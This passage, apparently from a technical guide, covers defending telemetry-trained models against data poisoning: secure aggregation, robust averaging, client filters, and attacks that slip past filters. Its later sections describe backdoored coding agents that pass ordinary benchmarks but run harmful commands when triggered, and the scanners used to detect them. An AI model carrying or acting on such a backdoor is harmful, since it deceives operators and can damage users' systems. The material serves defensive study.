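| Client C | 10 | 91 | 20 |
| Total, wrapped at 101 | 20 | 68 | 53 |

Client A's numbers, 58 and 50, add up to 108, which wraps around to 7. Either number alone is random and reveals nothing about that value. Each server adds up its own column, and only the two totals are combined. Their sum is 68 + 53 = 121, which wraps around to 20. The operator learns the sum of the three values but not the individual values. The values stay private as long as the servers don't pool their columns, so separate organisations should run them.

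#### Proving that a hidden value is allowed

Without a check, client C could split 90 instead of 10, and neither server would detect it. Real systems wrap around at a very large number, so one client could add billions to the total. Prio therefore requires each client to attach a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the servers verify that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For a yes-or-no value x, the statement could be that x × (x − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. A larger number can be sent as binary digits, with a proof that each digit is 0 or 1, so three digits allow only the values 0 to 7. The servers check the proof together by exchanging messages about their shares, then accept or reject the report.

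Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, distinguish valid reports from correct ones. If the allowed range for a task is 0 to 60 seconds, no client can report a million seconds or −20. But a user who took 30 seconds can still report 60, and the protocol isn't designed to prevent that. If honest users average 10 seconds and 1% of reports falsely give 60, the average rises by half a second.

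This is still much better than with noisy reports. For the 100 home pages, a client would send 100 hidden numbers and a proof that one of them is 1 and the rest are 0. A fake client then counts as one client, so 1% of senders can give an unused page a share of 1%, compared with 59% under noisy reports. The servers can add noise to the totals afterwards for differential privacy, and an attacker who controls only clients can't skip that step.

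The server in F-Secure's detector needed only the sum of its clients' tables, so a system like Prio could compute the same table if the operator listed the program pairs in advance. The proof would block the negative launch counts that one attack relied on. It would probably allow another attack, which added about 15 false launches to each of several hundred unrelated pairs, because 15 is an ordinary count.

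#### Fake clients and dishonest servers

DAP does not require clients to authenticate, and Geoghegan and colleagues explain that an application without a login has no obvious way to do it. They suggest combining authentication with a limit on each client's uploads where clients do have identities. The second server never deals with clients directly, so a report has to include evidence that this server can check, such as a Privacy Pass token. An issuer checks the client and gives it the token, an anonymous ticket that others can later verify without learning which client received it. The issuer could give each account ten tokens a day, which would limit fake clients while leaving the reports anonymous.

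Fake clients threaten privacy here as well as accuracy. To protect individuals, the servers release a total only after a minimum number of reports have arrived. If the minimum is 100 and an attacker sends 99 of the 100 reports, anyone who knows those 99 values can subtract them from the total and learn the value of the one honest report.

The protocol keeps individual values secret as long as one server is honest, but a single dishonest server can change the total by any amount. An operator that trains on the total therefore has to trust both organisations to calculate it correctly.

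#### Current status and users

DAP is close to becoming a standard. The IETF published draft 20 on October 21, 2026. The working group has reached consensus, but the draft still awaits a write-up and other documents it depends on. One of those, the IRTF's *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, covers the underlying cryptography and has been in a final poll of the research group's steering body since October 18.

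DAP is already in use, although the standard isn't finished. The nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, known for the Let's Encrypt certificate service, runs a DAP service called Divvi Up. Pitman (2023), in *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox*, announced that a deployment for Firefox was under way. Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via the Distributed Aggregation Protocol*, name Firefox among the applications that now send data to Divvi Up. According to their slides, *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, the service has handled 4.5 billion reports in more than three years, with bursts of 450 million a week. They estimate that running the second server for 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month, or less than half a cent per thousand reports.

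The main limitation for machine learning is that the operator gets only statistics. Prio's current version can compute sums, averages, histograms and linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. That is enough for a table of counts or a very simple model, but a coding assistant can't learn to write code from such statistics about its users' prompts.

### Hidden updates in federated learning

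Federated learning avoids this limitation because the server only has to add up the clients' model updates. The updates can still reveal private data, since they reflect the text that produced them. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates and gives the server only their sum.

Besides splitting updates between servers, clients can hide them with matching masks. Suppose one client's update is 3 and another's is 5, and the two secretly agree on the random number 40. The first sends 3 + 40 = 43 and the second sends 5 − 40 = −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct sum. Real updates contain millions of numbers, each with its own mask.

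When the server can't see individual updates, it can't spot a malicious one or compare one client's update with the others, as many robust averaging methods require. Talwar (2022) warns in *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* that with standard protocols, a client may have a large influence on the sum of the updates without anyone detecting it.

Limiting the size of each update reduces that influence. Engineers usually measure size as the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, so an update of (3, 4) has length 5. Suppose the server averages updates from 1,000 clients and honest updates have length 1. Without a limit, one malicious client could send an update of length 1,000 and move the average by 1, about as far as all the honest clients together would if their updates were identical. With a limit of 1, it can move the average by at most 0.001. The researchers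 who doubted that attacks on production federated learning would do much damage relied partly on this kind of limit.

The server has to enforce the limit, because a malicious client would ignore a rule in its own software, but it must do so without seeing the updates. Rothblum, Omri and colleagues (2023) designed a proof called PINE that makes this possible. Each client splits its update between two servers, as in Prio, and proves that the update's length is within the limit. PINE checks the length exactly with little extra communication, whereas earlier methods either sent much more data or checked it only approximately.

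Standardisation of PINE has stalled: Chen and Patton last revised their Internet-Draft, *Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement (PINE) VDAF* (2025), in February 2025, and it has since expired. Divvi Up describes a research prototype that connects its servers to Flower, a framework for federated learning. Both PINE and this prototype are less mature than the service Firefox uses for statistics.

Even an exact size limit protects only against a small number of malicious clients, because honest updates often point in different directions and partly cancel out. If 950 honest updates of length 1 were completely unrelated, they would contribute a length of only about 0.03 to an average over 1,000 clients. Fifty fake clients that all sent updates of length 1 in the same direction would contribute 0.05, outweighing the honest clients without exceeding the limit. Fifty clients are expensive if each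 needs an attested phone, but they cost a few dollars if each needs only an email account.

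## Limiting and filtering what each sender contributes

An operator that accepts reports from the public has to assume that some dishonest senders will get past its identity checks. It can still limit their effect on the model by rejecting impossible values, restricting how much each sender counts, dropping senders that look suspicious, and training in a way that tolerates some bad data.

F-Secure's researchers tried most of these defences on the detector they had attacked, which looks for rare process launches. In the attacks, a malicious client either reported a chosen pair of programs more often or added unrelated rare launches to shift the detector's thresholds.

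### Rejecting impossible values

Kirichenko and colleagues advise operators to define the format and acceptable range of every field, and to reject any report that breaks these rules before it reaches the totals. These checks are enough to stop negative launch counts. They take little effort and hardly affect honest users, as long as the ranges exclude only impossible values, not unusual ones.

Such ranges have to be wide enough to accept the busiest honest client, which in F-Secure's fleet of 247 reported about 65 launches per second. A limit of 100 per second would allow that client, but it would also allow an attacker to report 8.64 million launches a day, 38% as many as the whole fleet reported. In the attacks on this fleet, the largest set of unrelated launches came to only four per second, well below that limit.

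### Capping or normalising each sender

A cap limits how much one sender can contribute. Normalising gives every sender the same total weight, for example by turning each client's launch counts into shares that add up to 1. Without either, F-Secure's busiest client supplied a quarter of all launches. If all 247 clients counted equally, each would make up about 0.4% of the total weight.

An attacker who wants to push down one of the detector's thresholds needs a share of all launches about equal to its percentile. Suppose malicious clients fill their whole tables with rare launches. The number of clients they need is then

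10% ÷ 0.405% = 24.7, or 25 clients

for the 10% threshold, and

1% ÷ 0.405% = 2.5, or 3 clients

for the 1% threshold. One client is still enough for anything finer. The same calculation for larger fleets gives these numbers of malicious clients:

| Threshold to move | 247 clients | 3,149 clients | 40,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 25 | 315 | 4,000 |
| Lowest 1% | 3 | 32 | 400 |
| Lowest 0.1% | 1 | 4 | 40 |
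| Lowest 0.01% | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A large fleet therefore protects the thresholds when all clients have equal weight, but much less when their contributions are only loosely capped. If F-Secure had capped each client at ten times the average, and only the busiest client had exceeded the cap, that client would still have contributed about 5% of the launches, more than enough to move the 1% threshold.

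Equal weights also do little to protect individual rare pairs, because the share of all launches an attacker needs to make a pair look normal varies by pair and can be tiny. In the earlier example, Word would start the command prompt in 10 of every million launches if programs started one another at random. Among 3,149 equally weighted clients, that comes to 0.00001 × 3,149, or about 3% of one client's weight, which a single client could supply.

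Marchal and colleagues tested normalising, combined with mild trimming, on 3,149 clients, but one attacker still moved four of the five chosen pairs into the least suspicious category. Some attacks became easier. Making the command prompt look like a normal parent of the archiving tool cabarc.exe took almost 2.7 million launches before normalising and about 40,000 after. Very active honest clients had been diluting the attacker's reports, and normalising reduced those clients' influence.

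A compromise is to let heavy users count for more, but with diminishing returns, as Bursztein recommends. For instance, if a user's first report counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, ten reports have a total weight of 2.9 and a thousand have 7.5. An attacker would then do better to spread a thousand reports evenly over 100 accounts, for a total weight of 293, so the protection from decaying weights depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. No kind of cap would have helped in the example of the little-used payment library, where each of the 60 fake clients sent a single report.

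### Filtering out suspicious clients

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that looking for clients with unusual data would not identify malicious ones in their dataset, because honest clients differed too much from one another. When they plotted the scores of launches on four clients, the curves had completely different shapes. They had considered two methods of this kind. One grouped similar clients together and rejected those left over, and the other rejected any client too far from the combined table.

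Marchal and colleagues tested AUROR, an existing filter, on clients that were each described by 18 numbers. For each number, AUROR splits the clients into two groups and treats the smaller group as suspicious. In this test, it discarded any client that fell in the smaller group for at least four of the numbers. AUROR had found every malicious client in earlier experiments with handwritten digits and traffic signs, where 10% to 30% of the clients were malicious.

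On F-Secure's telemetry, AUROR discarded 568 of the 3,149 clients (18%) when nobody was attacking, because it always splits clients into two groups, even when there is only one kind. Marchal and colleagues also report a false-positive rate of 0.3% for AUROR on a larger set of tables, which is hard to reconcile with 18%. AUROR also missed attackers who worked together. When 50 clients shared the work of promoting one pair, it found only seven of them in the worst case.

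#### Looking only where the attack must show

The researchers had more success with their own filter, which uses the same 18 numbers differently. For each of the detector's nine rarer categories, the filter calculates the share of a client's launches that fall into it and the share that come from its most frequent pair. It learns a boundary around the values that are usual in honest clients' tables and discards any client that falls outside it.

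This works because honest clients are alike in having very few launches in the rarest categories. In a sample of 500 clients, the most frequent pair in one such category typically made up about 0.001% of a client's launches. After an attack with 1,630 false launches, that share rose to between 1% and 10%. This large increase would be hard to notice when comparing whole tables.

In the main tests, the filter caught all 1,000 poisoned tables for each of the five chosen pairs, with both kinds of attack. When up to 50 clients shared an attack, it missed one client in one test. Patel (2021) points out in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* that this miss would hardly have mattered, since the client supplied only 2% of the launches the attack needed.

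However, Marchal and colleagues used two settings to get the perfect scores, a strict one against attacks that promoted a pair and a lenient one against unrelated launches. In an earlier trial, the lenient setting missed 23 of 4,500 poisoned tables. If one client carries the whole attack, one missed table is enough for it to succeed, and an attacker who can choose which computer to take over might look for one whose poisoned table would go undetected.

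They then ran the lenient version for three months in 2020 on more than 40,000 tables a day. It discarded 20 to 80 a day, and performance stayed steady without retraining. No known attack occurred during the trial, so it measured false alarms and not detection.

#### Comparing a client with its own past

When clients differ from one another but each changes little from day to day, an operator can compare each one with its own history. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on a client that normally reported 93,423 launches. Adding either 13,683 or 145,920 false launches visibly changed the curve of the client's scores near zero. Adding a few hundred did not, although an attacker needs only a few hundred for some pairs.

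The comparison also fails if the client was malicious from the start, because its history is then false too. Someone who opens an account for an attack can send modest amounts of false data from the first day, or behave well until the attack. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) conclude in *SLSGD* that nobody can identify a poisoner with certainty from past behaviour.

History checks require the operator to store data about every client and link its reports over time, which privacy protections may prevent. Marchal and colleagues rejected them as too resource-intensive for a large fleet with frequent retraining. *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation* (Al Mallah, López and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for federated learning, in which the server records how each client's training develops. It targets attacks that disrupt training in general, which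 should leave a clearer trace than a few hundred extra launches.

### Averages that tolerate false values

An operator that can't tell which clients are malicious can still limit the damage by the way it combines all the reports. Suppose ten clients each report a number. Eight are honest and report 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12, which average 10. The other two can report anything.

The median of ten numbers is halfway between the fifth and sixth when they are sorted. A trimmed mean drops the b lowest and b highest numbers and averages the rest. The table shows the results if both malicious clients report 500 and if both report 12.

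| Method | Both report 500 | Both report 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 108 | 10.4 |
| Median | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 1 | 71.5 | 10.5 |
| Trimmed mean, b = 2 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

With b = 2, the attackers can move the result by at most half a unit, even if they report a billion. With b = 1, one of the two 500s remains and distorts the average. The operator therefore has to choose b at least as large as the number of malicious clients, without knowing that number. The operator also has to keep b below half the number of clients so that some values remain after trimming.

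In federated learning, the server can trim each of the millions of numbers in a model update separately. Xie and colleagues prove that this keeps the error within a limit, but the limit grows quickly. If k clients take part in each round, q clients are malicious and the server trims b from each end, the limit includes the factor

k(k + b) / (k − b − q)²

With 100 clients, this factor is 1.7 when b and q are both 10, 8.1 when they are 30, and 145 when they are 45. So although the proof covers any number of malicious clients below half, its guarantee becomes weak as the number approaches half.

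#### Why robust averaging failed on rare pairs

For the process-launch detector, Marchal and colleagues replaced the sum of the clients' counts with a median or a trimmed mean. The median and a trimmed mean that dropped the top 50% of counts both worked against one attacker who promoted a pair. With five attackers, each method failed for four of the five pairs, and with ten, each failed for all five.

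Five of the 3,149 clients were attackers, but the median for each pair covered only the clients that had reported it. At most five of those were honest, so the attackers were usually the majority. The attack failed on one pair, Microsoft Teams starting Outlook, which was the one with five honest reporters. Counting clients that had not reported a pair as zero would not help, because the median for nearly every rare pair would then be zero and the detector could no longer tell those pairs apart.

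The median gave no protection against false pairs of unrelated rare launches, even with one attacker. Often no honest client had reported those pairs, so the median was the attacker's value.

These methods also changed the detector when there was no attack. The next table compares the defences in the tests on 3,149 clients. The last column shows how far the category of a common pair moved on average once the defence was in place.

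| Defence | One client promotes a pair | Five clients promote a pair | One client adds unrelated launches | Average change without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising | Fails for 4 of 5 pairs | Fails | Fails | 0.75 categories |
| Median | Works | Fails for 4 of 5 pairs | Fails | 0.92 |
| Trimming the top 50% | Works | Fails for 4 of 5 pairs | Mostly fails | 1.13 |
| AUROR | Finds 87% to 100% of poisoned tables | Finds 2 to 5 of the 5 clients | Finds 66% to 96% | 0.26 |
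| F-Secure's filter | Finds all | Finds all | Finds all | 0.14 |

Using the median or 50% trimming moved some pairs by as many as five categories. A very suspicious launch could therefore be placed among the most ordinary ones, as if someone had poisoned the detector.

### Training separate models and letting them vote

An operator can get a firmer guarantee by dividing the senders into groups, training a separate model on each group's reports, and having the models vote on every decision. A poisoned report then affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote per decision, even if it corrupts that model completely.

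Suppose the winning answer has A votes and the runner-up has B. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After m corrupted models, the original answer still wins if

A − m > B + m, which means m < (A − B) / 2

For example, suppose 101 models classify a program, with 70 voting malicious and 31 voting benign. The gap is 39 votes, so the verdict holds even if 19 models are corrupted, which would leave the vote at 51 to 50 at worst. Corrupting 20 could reverse it. The guarantee varies by decision, and a single corrupted model could reverse a verdict that starts at 51 to 50.

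This argument holds whatever the poisoned data look like, so an attacker can't get around it by making false reports resemble honest ones. It does require that adding a report doesn't move the other reports to different groups. If the operator assigned reports to groups in rotation as they arrived, one extra report at the beginning would shift all the others, and every model would change.

#### Why to divide by sender

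If an operator assigned individual reports to groups at random, one account that sent 1,000 reports would almost certainly reach all 101 models. Even 100 reports would reach about 64 models, more than the 19 that can be corrupted without changing the verdict. If the operator assigns accounts to groups instead, all of an account's reports go to one model, and the guarantee covers 19 dishonest accounts no matter how many reports each one sends.

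Twenty accounts may cost less than a meal, so the operator should group senders by the identity that is most expensive to obtain. A security company could put all of one customer's laptops in the same group. It could also calculate the group from the customer's number and a secret key, because an attacker might otherwise work out which account numbers fall into which groups and open one account in each.

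The drawback of voting is that each model learns from only about 1% of the data. With 3,149 clients and 101 groups, a model would learn from about 31 clients. A rare program used by three honest clients would appear in at most three groups, leaving at least 98 models with no data on it. In a detector that treats unfamiliar launches as suspicious, this is good protection, since an attacker would have to make a program look normal to 51 models. But honest users of a rare program would also need it to look normal to 51 models.

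The method suits decisions with a few possible answers, such as whether to block a file or show a suggestion, but not a coding assistant that writes text, because 101 models would rarely write the same function in the same way. Training 101 large models would also be very expensive. Bursztein describes a related design, PATE, which combines models trained on separate parts of the data. PATE was designed to protect the privacy of the training data, so it adds noise to the combined decision.

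### How attackers get past filters

#### Poisoning slowly

If a filter learns what is normal from recent data, an attacker can gradually shift what it accepts. Suppose traffic on a network route averages 100 units, and the filter accepts any week whose average is within 10% of the previous week's. An attacker who adds junk traffic can raise the average by 9% a week, to 109, then 118.8, then 129.5, and nearly double it in eight weeks without exceeding the limit.

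Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied this kind of attack on a detector for backbone networks, the long-distance links that carry traffic between cities. The detector learns the main patterns in how traffic on the links normally rises and falls, and raises an alarm when too much of the current traffic doesn't fit them. It retrains every week, after removing any anomalies it has detected. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic first sends junk traffic along the same route, to make large swings look normal to the detector.

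The researchers simulated this on measurements from Abilene, an American research network with 12 sites, and reported the results in an extended abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008). The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data, and 24% when the attacker poisoned a single week and increased traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%. The attacker did best by adding junk when traffic was already heavy, which requires knowing only the current traffic on the link where the junk enters.

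The slow version worked better. When the attacker raised the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, half of the floods got past the detector, because each week's poisoned traffic helped define what the detector would accept the next week.

Rubinstein and colleagues defended the detector by changing its measure of spread from variance, which reacts strongly to extreme values, to the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. In the example with ten clients, two reports of 500 raise the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) to 196, but the median absolute deviation is only 1.5. The new detector resisted poisoning much better than the old one and performed about as well on clean data.

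Robust statistics succeeded here and failed on F-Secure's telemetry mainly because of how many values were available for each estimate. A backbone link produces a measurement every five minutes, or 2,016 a week, so there are plenty of honest values to outweigh the false ones. A rare pair of programs in F-Secure's data may have only three values, which is too few for this to work.

An operator can also update the filter less often. A filter that compared each week with the original 100 units would reject the attack in the second week, but it would also reject legitimate growth in a network. F-Secure's filter worked for three months without retraining because its 18 numbers changed little with ordinary drift. Marchal and colleagues note that a filter retrained every six months gives an attacker far fewer chances to poison the filter itself than one retrained daily.

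#### Designing data to pass the filter

Slow poisoning exploits a filter's memory, but attackers who know how a filter works can also beat it in a single round. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five common filters that remove unusual examples before training. One of them drops an example if it is far from its five nearest neighbours. Six identical examples can get past this rule, however unusual they are, because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero. A telemetry operator can't simply delete duplicates to stop this, because thousands of honest users may accept the same code suggestion.

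Other filters measure how far an example lies from the average of its class. A small number of poisoned examples hardly moves that average, so copies don't help. Instead, the attacker calculates where the filter's boundary lies and looks for the most harmful examples inside it. This search is hard because every candidate changes the model that the operator will train. Koh and colleagues simplified it by choosing a bad model first and then working out which examples would make training produce it. These examples fit the bad model well, so a filter that drops examples that fit the trained model poorly doesn't catch them either.

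With 3% of the training data poisoned, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The training-data filters stopped all the existing attacks that were not designed to evade them, so an operator who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

The attacker in these experiments had the clean training data, the test data and full knowledge of the training procedure, which few outsiders have. The models were also simple, adding up weighted features, and a person might have noticed that the poisoned messages were odd. But nobody can read millions of reports a day, and an attacker who runs the client can learn a good deal about a filter by watching how the next model behaves.

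F-Secure's filter has not been tested this way. Its designers chose the 18 numbers after studying their own attacks, then tried the filter only on those attacks. An attacker might evade it by reporting extra launches to dilute the false ones, since all 18 numbers are shares of a client's total. To dilute 1,630 false launches to the level of a typical honest client, a single client would have to report about 163 million launches in all, which any reasonable cap would prevent. The attacker could instead spread the 1,630 over about 1,800 clients of average size, and stopping that would depend on the identity checks. In this case, the cap, the filter and the identity checks would each be much weaker without the others.

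#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent filters have performed well against the attacks their designers chose to test. SecureLearn, a method from Paracha's doctoral thesis (2026), combines filtering with adversarial training, in which a model also learns from deliberately altered examples. It kept accuracy above 90% against three poisoning attacks on four kinds of model, including decision trees and neural networks. Recall, the share of relevant cases that a model finds, stayed above 75%, so a model could still miss nearly a quarter of them.

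Attackers who adapt remain a problem. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that an attack that imitated honest noise defeated their method for finding fake clients. Attackers may also target the tools that warn of drift. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on detectors meant to notice when malware has changed. If an operator relies on such a detector to decide when to retrain or which reports to inspect, the detector needs the same protection as the model.

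### The honest users whom filters discard

When attacks are rare, nearly all the clients a filter removes will be honest. At its strict setting, F-Secure's filter flagged 241 of 3,149 clients when there was no attack. If five attackers had joined and the filter had caught them all, 98% of the flagged clients would still have been honest. Marchal and colleagues report that about 85% of the clients flagged at this setting were malicious, but they had poisoned 1,000 of the 3,149 tables in that test.

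The lenient setting discarded about 40 tables a day in the three-month trial. Most came from clients that the filter flagged only once, probably because of something unusual that day. A few dozen clients were flagged between 10 and 45 times, and the researchers investigated 20 of them:

| What they found | Clients |
|---|---|
| Servers running repeated maintenance tasks | 5 |
| Rare but harmless software that starts many programs | 4 |
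| A new installation of the monitoring software | 3 |
| Software installation, updates or troubleshooting | 3 |
| Security staff testing the computer's defences | 2 |
| A user doing unusual work, such as analysing malware | 1 |
| A fault that started the same program over and over | 1 |
| Nothing unusual | 1 |

Marchal and colleagues argue that dropping some of these clients improves the detector. The security tests and malware analysis involved real malicious programs, and a detector that learned to classify them as normal would miss them elsewhere. Excluding the four users of rare software is harder to justify. The detector never learns from their computers, so it may keep raising alarms about programs they use every day, and they have no way to correct it. In a code editor, a similar filter would probably drop people who work in uncommon programming languages, and suggestions for those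 languages would stay poor.

Marchal and colleagues suggest a separate model for groups such as servers, or a list of approved exceptions. They also recommend having people monitor the results when an automatic filter isn't reliable enough. Staff could plausibly look at 40 clients a day, but the strict setting flagged about 6% of honest tables, so in a fleet of 40,000 they would have about 2,400 to review.

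## Testing a retrained model and recovering from poisoned data

Some false reports will get past any filter, but the operator may still catch them by testing the retrained model before users get it. If the tests also miss them, the harm depends on how fast staff can restore a good model and find the false reports.

### Checks before release

A golden dataset is a fixed, checked set of examples that a model must handle correctly before release. Bursztein recommends a mix of known attacks and normal content that represents what the system sees. The hypothetical security company's set might include Word starting the command prompt, which the detector must flag, and a common printer driver, which it must not block. Analysts should label the examples, because an attacker might have supplied some of the labels if the company took them from last month's telemetry.

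A single pass mark for the whole golden dataset can let through a model that fails every case of one kind. If the dataset has 5,000 cases and the pass mark is 99%, a model could fail 50 cases, including all 20 that concern one payment library, and still be released. A separate minimum for each group of cases prevents this. But a golden dataset detects only the problems someone thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's required evaluations had no test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

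Bursztein also suggests a dark launch, in which the new model receives copies of live requests while users see only the old model's answers. Backtesting does the same with stored traffic. Neither needs labels, so both can cover millions of inputs missing from the golden dataset. But if the old model already has the fault, comparing the two models won't reveal it. Slow poisoning also causes little change between consecutive versions. A detector that changes 0.2% of its verdicts each week looks stable, but up to 2.6% may be different after 13 weeks. The operator should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed reference version from several months ago.

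In a limited rollout, perhaps 1% of users get the new model for a few hours. This can expose faults that appear only in real use, such as a blocked file that leads customers to call support. Fake clients may be among the 1%, so the operator also needs evidence that those clients can't forge, such as a security scanner's findings.

Operators can set alarms on a detector's thresholds, the error rate on a reviewed sample, or the share of requests that the model blocks. This kind of monitoring showed Cursor's staff that Composer's edit rate was falling. An alarm on F-Secure's thresholds would probably have caught the larger of the two attacks that used unrelated launches, but not the smaller.

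| Check | General damage | Errors on chosen inputs | Backdoor with a secret trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden dataset | Yes | Only if the set includes those inputs | Only if the set includes the trigger |
| Old and new models on the same traffic | Yes | If the inputs are common enough and the old model is clean | Only if someone sends the trigger |
| Limited rollout | Yes | If users notice | Unlikely, since the attacker can wait for the full release |
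| Alarms on thresholds and error rates | Yes | If the change is larger than normal drift | No |

### How many tests it takes

Suppose poisoning makes a model wrong on one input in 10,000. The chance that n random tests all miss the error is 0.9999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

With 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing the error is only about 10%.

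Even 30,000 tests are enough only if someone recognises the error. Suppose the old model gets 2% of inputs wrong for ordinary reasons, and poisoning raises this to 2.01%. An operator who only compares the two error rates would need about 31 million random cases per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both models on the same inputs and checking where they disagree takes far fewer. If ordinary retraining changes 0.5% of answers, 30,000 inputs will produce about 150 ordinary disagreements and three caused by the poisoning. Staff could read all of them in a day, though they would still have to work out which three the poisoning caused.

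Random tests are very unlikely to find a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in normal traffic. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities. At a million tests per second, trying them all would take about four years.

### Backdoored coding agents that pass ordinary tests

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 paper from Microsoft and Northeastern University, showed that a backdoored coding agent can do well on ordinary tests. The researchers poisoned two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, during post-training, which adapts a general model to a particular kind of work. When the agent encountered a trigger in a file or other working material, it issued a harmful command, and the software around the model ran it. The commands deleted files, leaked data or gave an attacker remote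 access.

The researchers first trained the models on a dataset that included poisoned examples, and this training made the models worse at ordinary coding. They then used a short period of reinforcement learning on clean tasks to restore the lost ability. The table shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, and the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar code.

| Model and stage | Ordinary coding score | Backdoor success |
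|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, clean | 42.9% | – |
| After poisoning | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| After 12 steps of clean training | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters, clean | 54.3% | – |
| After poisoning | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| After 22 steps of clean training | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model nearly recovered, and on another benchmark it scored higher than the clean version. The larger one stayed seven points below its clean version on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because it ran out of time more often. An operator who could compare it with the clean model would probably have investigated that drop, but someone who downloaded only the poisoned model would have had no reason to. False activations were rare, with a rate of zero in 11 of the 12 main test conditions.

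Syros and colleagues also made a backdoor that activated only when the surrounding software offered one particular tool, and never in a different coding program. Operators should therefore test a model with the same software and tools that their users have.

An attacker who only sends telemetry would find this much harder, because the researchers controlled the whole training process and needed a lot of poisoned data. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the backdoor never worked on unfamiliar code. It became reliable at one for every two. Poisoned examples then made up a quarter of the full training set, because the researchers also added extra harmless examples. By contrast, *Malice in Agentland* reports that a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential information with over 80% success. The two studies used different models and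 tests, so an operator can't apply either study's numbers to its own pipeline.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned saved models can both let an attacker run code remotely. An operator that starts from someone else's model should therefore test it before adding any telemetry.

### What backdoor scanners find and miss

A scanner looks for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built one that relies on a weakness of backdoored models, which is that they tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

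1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. Collect the pieces of text that keep recurring.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions. With a real trigger, the model largely processes the trigger separately from the question, its output becomes less varied, and its answer differs from the usual one.
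4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It often didn't need the exact trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. On a set of backdoored Llama models, the scanner found 83% of the backdoors, while two other scanners found 77% and 42%.

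It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, 13 tests would still produce no false alarms about 5% of the time. Even a 5% rate would give a company that releases a model every five hours a false alarm about every four days.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one part of a defence. A telemetry operator has the files, but the tests covered only backdoors learned from examples that the model was trained to reproduce. Nobody has shown that the scanner can find a backdoor that fake clients created by accepting some suggestions and rejecting others.

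Triggers without a fixed wording are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted, only one was related to the backdoor. The test used simple sampling rather than the full scanner, but it suggests that a backdoor tied to a subject may not leak a recognisable phrase.

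Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for a backdoor's trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. The method compares how training changed the suspect model's weights with how it changed those of a few clean models trained from the same starting point. It identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but in none of 16 models from an attacker who knew how to evade it. That attacker controlled which weights training could change, which someone who only sends reports can't do. A telemetry operator would have more trouble supplying the clean models, because after a year of training on public reports it may not know which of its models are clean. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters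 to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where 1.00 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. A model contains countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any backdoor would produce many false alarms. The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues count against the strongest version of this claim, since their search for candidates used no knowledge of the attacker's aim. But someone still had to decide which kinds of change to measure in the last step, which compared responses for similarity in one set of tests and counted security flaws in the other.

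### Checking a model that changes every few hours

Suppose a model is retrained every five hours, as Cursor's is, and collection and training leave one hour for tests. A classifier can handle 30,000 cases in that hour at about eight per second. But if each test of a coding agent takes ten minutes, 30,000 tests would need 5,000 machines for the whole hour. People have no time to read the cases where the models disagree, and delaying the rollout also delays the data for the next cycle.

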